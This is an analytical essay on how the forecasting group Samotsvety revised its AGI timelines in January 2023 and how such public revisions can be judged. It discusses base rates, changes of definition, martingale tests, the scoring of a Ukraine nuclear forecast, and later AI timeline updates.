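### The stated reasons

Yagudin and colleagues called the September figures "a bit lower" than the new ones. They attributed the change to more time with the arguments, less reliance on base rates, and experience with current AI systems.

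The forecasters gave one example of an argument that had taken them time, which was how much to worry about selection effects in the arguments that reach them. The day before the new timelines came out, Sempere (2023) explained this worry at length in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*. He wrote that a small and intelligent community had spent years building the case that AI is dangerous, and that no community had put the same effort into the case against. He quoted a Samotsvety colleague who compared this to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so even a fair-minded reader of the literature may find the defenders' case stronger, whether or not they are right. One reader replied that this imbalance matters less as a debate gets older, because few important arguments are left to find.

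The group listed the worry about selection effects among the causes of its move to earlier dates, although that worry alone is a reason to discount the arguments for early AGI. Perhaps the forecasters decided that they had discounted those arguments too much, but they did not say so. It is unclear from the rationale whether this consideration moved anyone's dates earlier or later.

Sempere was more sceptical than the group's averages. He gave about a 40% chance that building advanced power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070, put the chance of "doom" at around 10%, and did not think AGI soon was particularly likely. All eight January forecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2060. That is compatible with his 40% estimate, because a system might pass a test of conversation without being able to plan and seek power. He also thought that AI might meet a given definition of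 AGI and still change the world no more than the industrial revolution did.

In his essay, he saw some danger that putting his views into words would lead him to rationalise them, and thought he might want to revise his forecasts because of a feeling of unease rather than the reasons he could give for it. If so, a forecaster can honestly state reasons for a revision and still leave out what caused it. The essay received 438 points and 116 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, according to the forum's list of posts about Samotsvety, while the new timelines received 120 points and nine comments.

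The shift away from base rates is easier to examine. Some of the forecasters still gave substantial weight to Laplace's rule, which Sempere had used for his nuclear base rate. After n years without an event, the rule gives a probability of m/(n + m + 1) that it will happen within the next m years. If the count starts in 1956, when AI became a field of research, 66 years had passed without AGI by 2022. The rule then gives a 20/87, or 23%, chance of AGI within the next 20 years and a 78/145, or 54%, chance by 2100.

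Laplace's rule oddly implies here that AI researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year. The group also mentions the researcher Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", which use the same kind of reasoning with a more plausible starting probability. According to Epoch AI's summary, they give AGI an 11% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

Giving less weight to numbers like these can change a forecast a lot without any new evidence. Suppose a forecaster gets 23% from Laplace's rule and 60% from thinking directly about AI research. Weighting the two equally gives about 42%, and cutting the weight on Laplace's rule to a quarter of the total gives about 51%.

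Yagudin and colleagues wrote that, instead of using base rates, the group increasingly considered how AI might progress year by year, how likely a slowdown was, and how likely a war was over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. They thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without a Chinese blockade or invasion. If they meant a proportional increase, the probability would rise from 31% overall to about 37% without such a conflict. They must then have put the chance of a blockade or invasion at one in six or more, even if they assumed that it would rule out AGI by 2030. Because they gave this conditional estimate, a reader who thinks a conflict is less likely than that can adjust the forecast upwards.

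The last reason was the forecasters' own experience, which included spending significant time using state-of-the-art AI systems, seeing other people build new applications on them, and reading that Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. *AI timelines, AI skepticism, and lock-in*, an issue of van der Merwe and Stafforini's newsletter, put the investment at $10 billion. Stafforini had taken part in the group's discussions or forecasts.

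OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two months before the meeting, but Yagudin and colleagues do not name it. It was probably among the systems the forecasters had used. Readers cannot tell from the update how much ChatGPT changed the forecasts, because the group was also rethinking its base rates in the same months and did not say how much each reason mattered. Epoch AI's impression was that the move away from base rates was a large factor.

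### Was it the same question?

The 20 years in the September forecast ran until late 2042. The probability of AGI by the early 2040s rose from 32% to 50% in four months, which roughly doubled the odds, from 0.47 to 1. Interpolating between each forecaster's January answers gives an average of 52% by late 2042, a slightly larger increase. For 2100, the probability rose from 73% to 81%, which multiplied the odds by about 1.6. "A bit" is a fair description of the change for 2100, but it understates the change for the 2040s.

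Some of this increase may come from differences between the two exercises, but the change in averaging method does not explain it. In January the group reported ordinary means and excluded no one. Applying September's method to the January answers gives 30%, 64% and 82% for the three dates, all within one percentage point of the published figures.

The change in forecasters could matter more. Yagudin and colleagues described the two groups as very similar, and eight of the ten people they thanked had also taken part in September, but three September forecasters were missing. In September, one forecaster gave AGI within 20 years a 10% chance, whereas the lowest interpolated January figure for 2042 is about 36%. That person either raised their estimate sharply or did not submit a forecast in January, and the anonymous tables do not show which.

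The change of definition matters most. In January, AGI meant a system able to pass an "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges talk to AIs and people and try hard to identify the AI. The human participants had to have better general knowledge than 95% of the population and could consult experts. For the AI to pass, at least half of the judges had to find it more human than at least a third of the human participants.

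Sempere (2023) objected to this definition on the day of the meeting, arguing in *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test* that judges might still spot AIs by small quirks long after AI had transformed the economy. For instance, image generators of the time drew hands and teeth badly but could still replace many artists. On this view, a Turing test is harder to meet than September's economic definition, so switching to it should have made the forecasts later.

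Evidence from another group of forecasters suggests the opposite. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions. The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI", which had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests, was 2060. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI on almost exactly the FTX Foundation's definition. The comparison is rough, because about 33 people answered the first question and 78 the second, and the survey did not reward accuracy. But if Samotsvety's members responded similarly to the wording, the new definition alone could explain the doubling.

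The group's September answers also varied with the question. Eleven forecasters gave AGI a 73% chance by 2100, and the same eleven gave "transformative AI" an 81% chance by then if no catastrophe came first. That eight-point difference is as large as the January revision to the AGI forecast for 2100.

A reader called aogara questioned the group's definition, agreeing with Sempere that an AI might change the economy without passing the test, and adding that one that passed could still have little effect because of regulation or high running costs. The reader asked instead for forecasts of economic growth, of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), or of the first year in which world energy use exceeds 130% of its previous record. Sempere replied that GDP misses much of the value that technology creates, and gave Wikipedia as an example.

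Yagudin pointed out that the group had told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit" rather than literally. That removes trivial objections about how judges might detect an AI, and it makes the comparison with September more reasonable if everyone had the same idea of AGI both times. But readers then do not know exactly what the 31% or the 81% refers to. The reader accepted Yagudin's answer but still thought that people treat AGI too much as a single thing, when language, vision and robotics may advance at different speeds.

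### What others did with the numbers

Two readers recalculated the forecast from the published table. EdoArad fitted a curve to the answers. The comments under *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* give it as p = log₁₀(y − 2022)/2 − 0.15, where p is the probability of AGI by year y. Every doubling of the time since 2022 therefore adds 15 percentage points. EdoArad reasoned that a forecaster is as likely to be wrong by twice as many years as by half as many. The curve cannot hold indefinitely because it passes 100% in 2222.

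David Atkinson, who was updating Epoch's review, fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to each person's answers. He then combined the curves using their odds.

| Version | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published mean | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2041 |
| EdoArad | 30% | 57% | 79% | 2042 |
| Atkinson | 28% | 59% | 89% | 2043 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |

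The recalculations agree well up to 2050, so the averages for those years depend little on the method. Atkinson's figure for 2100, 89%, represents the forecasters' views less accurately. A gamma curve always rises towards 100%, so it cannot represent the view of F1 and F6 that AGI may never arrive. His figure is higher than six of the eight individual answers, and he gives AGI a 10% chance by 2024, earlier than any of the forecasters did.

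The last row comes from Epoch AI's review. Lifland had dismissed Metaculus in September, but his group's January figures were within two points of the site's on all three dates. The group had adapted its definition of AGI from a Metaculus question, so this agreement is only weak independent support for either forecast.

Atkinson's version was the one most later readers saw. Epoch first published its review, *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023), on 17 January, before Samotsvety met, and then replaced the old figures with 28%, 60% and 89%. Sevilla (2023) announced in *Literature review of TAI timelines* that Samotsvety's was the best-rated of the forecasts based on judgement rather than an explicit model. Eight Epoch staff members had divided their trust among five such forecasts, giving Samotsvety's an average of 40%,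 ahead of Metaculus with 23%. Five of the eight ranked Samotsvety's first.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also uses the figure of about 28% by 2030 and describes the group's forecasts as considerably earlier than those of 2022. It doesn't mention that the 2022 forecasts used an economic definition or that the group later changed to a Turing test. Its summary table instead assigns the January forecast the four-part Metaculus definition, which includes robotics. The article sensibly cautions that Samotsvety's members are unusually interested in AI and that skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to radically new events decades away.

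A commenter called MichaelStJules asked whether the group was also making AI forecasts over about a year, which would help readers decide how much weight to give its long-range forecasts and each of its members. Yagudin replied that he had recorded some loose expectations about the next generation of language models and had encouraged his colleagues to do the same, but did not intend to share his own on the forum. He had not yet written down his year-by-year expectations in reasonable detail, although the group had just named thinking year by year as one of its reasons for the revision.

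## How a public revision can be judged

A forecaster may change a number because something has happened or because the earlier number was poor. In October 2022, Sempere suspected that his own revision was partly due to a poor earlier number. Samotsvety published his worry that the March probability "wasn't a martingale" in a footnote to the new nuclear forecast.

### Coherence over time

Forecasts have the martingale property if today's probability equals the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that a crisis will worsen by next month, which would raise the forecast to 40%, and an 80% chance that it won't, which would lower it to 10%. Today's forecast should then be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%, or 16%. A forecaster who says 10% today is ignoring the 20% chance that the crisis will worsen.

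The property does not require rises and falls to be equally likely. The forecaster in this example expects to lower the number four times out of five. Forecasts that something will happen by a deadline often fall gradually, because each week without the event leaves less time for it to happen.

Sempere thought that the group, or at least he himself, had revised the forecast since March by more than the March number had allowed for. He concluded that the group should give probabilities closer to 50%. His colleagues replied that the March forecast had covered only one month, although the group had also presented the risk as a yearly rate. They added that events might simply have followed one of the worst 10 to 20% of paths. The group had not finished its post-mortem, which was also going to cover the members' personal updates from April on.

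The colleagues were right about the period, since the martingale property only connects forecasts of the same event. But suppose the yearly rate meant that the group expected London's monthly risk to stay at 0.012%. Its possible October estimates should then average 0.012%, and because probabilities can't be negative, an estimate at least k times that average can occur at most 1/k of the time. The first October figure, 0.055%, was 4.6 times March's, and an estimate that high could occur at most 22% of the time. For the corrected figure, 0.02%, the limit is 60%. The correction therefore made the colleagues' "bad luck" explanation, which had been just possible, easy to believe. Sempere moved the discussion to a footnote when the correction shrank the difference.

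*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a test of rationality from the same property. For a rational forecaster who starts at p, the squares of all the changes in the forecast until the outcome is known should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), which is the initial uncertainty.

Their example is a forecaster who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads, starting at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or 0% after the second, so the squared changes add up to 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and the total is 1/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

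The proof takes one line. If a forecast moves from p to q, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty. Since q must average p, the right side averages zero. Uncertainty is zero once the outcome is known, so the squared changes over the whole series must add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast.

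Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people, and found 20% more movement than the formula allows. Excess movement means forecasts tend to fall back towards 50%, so the earlier ones were too extreme. Sempere's correction therefore suits the problem he suspected, which is a common one.

The test can't show whether his group had that fault. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when the squared changes in a set of forecasts add up to at least 3. Samotsvety's largest AGI revision, from 32% to 50% for the early 2040s, adds 0.032, so the group would need more than ninety revisions of that size to reach that total. Revised dates are even harder to test because dates, unlike probabilities, have no fixed range, so a rational forecaster's expected date can swing widely.

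### Frequent updates and small ones

The size and frequency of a forecaster's changes can also be a clue to accuracy. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 forecasters in a four-year geopolitical tournament and found that the most accurate made frequent, small changes. On the tournament's scale, lower scores are better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5. A typical untrained forecaster, whose average change was 20 percentage points, had an expected score of 0.36. The expected score was 0.33 with an average change of 10 points and 0.39 with an average change of 31.

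Frequent updating and small changes were linked to accuracy for different reasons. Frequent updaters began no more accurate than anyone else but finished more accurate, which suggests that they learned from the news. People who made small changes were mostly more accurate from the start and had less to correct. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the final forecasts with every change 20 to 30% larger, accuracy improved slightly, by about 0.3%, so making smaller changes isn't enough to make a forecaster more accurate.

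Samotsvety's AGI forecast for the early 2040s moved 18 points in four months, with nothing published in between. By the tournament's standards, that is a large, infrequent update. But the tournament's median question was open for only 81 days, and Samotsvety's members may have changed their minds gradually in private. The nuclear forecast is a clearer example of infrequent updating. When the group called it out of date in October 2022, it referred readers to the Swift Centre's newer forecasts but did not publish a new figure.

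### Ukraine after the 16% forecast

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in the year after the group's October forecast, which put the chance at 16%. The Brier scores below compare that forecast with two others, using the single squared error.

| Forecast | Score after "no" | Score after "yes" | Probability given to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 95% |
| 16% | 0.0256 | 0.7056 | 84% |
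| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

The 5% forecast scores best, but all three put the probability of "no" at 50% or higher. A reader who had given them equal weight beforehand should now give them weights of about 41%, 37% and 22%. Even if 16% were exactly right, it would take about 180 independent questions of this kind to show with reasonable confidence that it beats 5%.

Of the seven forecasters, the one who gave 0.5% scored best. That person's October answers had failed two of the three consistency checks a reader ran on them, so scoring forecasts on a single outcome can easily give the best score to the least careful answer.

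Later reporting gives some idea of what the US government believed at the time. According to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, the 50% estimate that Woodward reported, which applied if Russian troops in Kherson were encircled, followed earlier estimates of 5% and 10%. The New York Times' *Biden's Armageddon Moment* ties a CIA warning of 50% or more to a different condition, a Russian collapse that opened the way to Crimea. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, used lower numbers in an interview quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *China may have stopped Putin from using nuclear weapons, Blinken says* (2025): "Even if the probability went from 5 to 15%".

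Blinken's 15% is close to the group's 16%, but he gave no time period and may have meant the numbers only as an illustration. The 50% doesn't contradict the group's forecast, because if the Russians had a one in five chance of being trapped, it would add only ten percentage points to the overall risk. Russia withdrew from Kherson in November 2022, so nobody found out what Putin would have done if his troops had been trapped.

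The reports do show that people with access to secret intelligence took the danger seriously. *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine* cites two senior officials who told Sciutto that the government had made serious preparations for a strike in late 2022. The reports also make the "no" harder to interpret, because President Biden warned Putin directly and Blinken believed that China had told Russia not to go ahead. If those warnings worked, the risk may have been high before they were given.

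Readers can check one of the group's reasons more easily than its number. A forecaster had written that using nuclear weapons would alienate neutral countries, above all India. According to ABC News, the US defence secretary told his Russian counterpart that October that China, India, Turkey and Israel would isolate Russia. The US government evidently considered this a serious deterrent, although nobody outside the Kremlin knows how much it influenced Putin.

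### AGI by 2026 and by 2030

In January 2023 the group put the chance of AGI, on average, at 10% by 2026 and 31% by 2030. The first date has almost arrived, but the forecast is hard to score. Yagudin and colleagues defined the arrival of AGI as the moment when someone develops a system *capable* of passing the adversarial Turing test, so the forecast event could happen without anyone running the test. They also named no one to decide when a system had met the spirit of that definition, so readers could disagree about whether the kind of AI Sempere had described, which transforms the economy but fails the test, counts as AGI.

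If AGI has not arrived by 2026, a 10% forecast for that year receives a Brier penalty of only 0.01, but the 2030 forecast should also fall. The original 31% included 10 points for the years up to 2026. Dividing the remaining 21 points by the 90% chance that AGI would not have arrived by then gives 23%. Anyone who accepted the January forecast and has since learned only that AGI did not arrive should now give 23% for 2030.

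Forecasters have learned a great deal since, and they still disagree. Lifland now works at the AI Futures Project with Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their median dates about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. These dates are for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August the project reported slightly earlier dates again. Kokotajlo's forecast implies that 31% by 2030 is clearly too low.

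Most experts on a larger panel would find Samotsvety's AGI forecast too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That is probably a harder standard than a Turing test, which explains some of the gap.

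The panel answered in April and May 2026, and the level given in one of its shorter-term forecasts was soon nearly reached. The forecast used a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of how long a software task can be, in human working time, before an AI's success rate falls below 80%. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) similarly reports that by early March a January forecast on METR's measure was clearly too conservative.

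Forecasts like these can expose a mistaken view of AI progress within months. Yagudin recorded loose expectations of this kind in 2023 but kept them private, so readers cannot use them to judge the group's figure for 2030.

### What moved the number?

Forecasts of when AGI would arrive moved closer in the first months of 2025 and further away in the second half of the year. Wiblin (2026) tried to work out whether research results or changes in mood caused these shifts. Readers of a single revision also have to work out its cause, which could be news, a new method, a new definition or a corrected mistake.

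In *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked writers to tell readers which considerations matter most to a conclusion, how confident they are in their main claims, and what kind of support each claim has. Samotsvety's October correction did well by this standard. The group dated it, attributed it to an aggregation error and linked to the old version, so readers could tell that the lower number didn't reflect better news from Ukraine. The January revision did worse, because the group gave reasons without saying how much each one mattered and used a different definition from September's.

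Lifland later tried to reconstruct how his own AGI forecasts had changed. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his median dates for AGI and his reasons.

| Date | Median | Lifland's reason |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had underestimated progress on two AI tests |
| January 2024 | 2038 | He forgets; probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
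| Mid-2024 | 2035 | He forgets; partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from a new model of timelines, and high scores on a research test |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a replacement model |

Lifland is candid in the table, which shows why forecasters need to write down their reasons at the time. The largest change, twelve years, has one of the vaguest explanations. It covers a period that includes the Samotsvety meeting of January 2023, for which he lists no figure of his own. The reason he half remembers for mid-2024 has as much to do with his company as with AI. Few forecasters would include such a reason in a public rationale, but readers would want to know it.

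The later entries are easier to interpret. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the new model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did. It attributes much of the difference to a modelling change that lowered the estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated. Several newspapers nevertheless compared the old forecast's most likely year with the new model's output at median settings, which is a different statistic. Some also mistook the website's default output, which was based on Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view. The project published a fuller table of its forecasts and changed the default.

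In April 2026 the project listed separate reasons for moving Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches that standard when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project had changed its method by switching to a new version of METR's measure, and it had added new evidence, the results for three new AI models. Both contributed to a faster estimated growth rate in the length of tasks AI can manage. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the task length he thought AI would have to handle to automate coding from three years to one, because one of the new models had impressed him.

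The list doesn't give the effect of each reason separately, but a reader can estimate one. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at Kokotajlo's new rate, out of a total shift of about a year and a half. The project's model allows the doublings to speed up, so the real effect was probably smaller. Readers can't make even this rough calculation from Samotsvety's January reasons.

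The August update separated a change of definition from its other changes. The forecasters specified that their dates now assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, because they had been unclear about this before. They also disclosed that Lifland had seen the results of a simplified model before choosing some of his settings. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if someone has seen a result before choosing the inputs, and Kokotajlo had found it reassuring that three methods gave him similar dates. Kokotajlo said he had guessed his own settings without working out the results.

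### Asking the same people again

The design of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, removes some of the ambiguity. The survey's eighth wave repeated a question from summer 2025 about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The scale ranks technologies by impact, with credit cards at 7 and the rise of humans at 10.

The institute compared only the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the people and the question were the same, these increases must come from changed answers. While 15% of participants raised their answers by more than a point, 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. The design cannot show whether news or further thought changed someone's mind, so readers still need the participants' reasons.

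The panel's AGI question also has a clear way to settle the outcome, because it asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists. But the institute could be more consistent about the standard. A footnote to its summary refers to beating top human performance, while the main text refers to beating the 90th percentile.

Samotsvety could have used the same approach in January 2023 by asking its forecasters both the economic question from September and the new Turing-test question. Comparing the September and January answers to the economic question would have shown how far their views had moved, and comparing the two January answers would have shown the effect of the definition. January 2023 appears to be the last time the group revised its AGI timelines in public, and 80,000 Hours still relied on those figures in its later review. The dates Lifland has published since then are his own,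 so readers cannot infer from them what his former co-forecasters now think.
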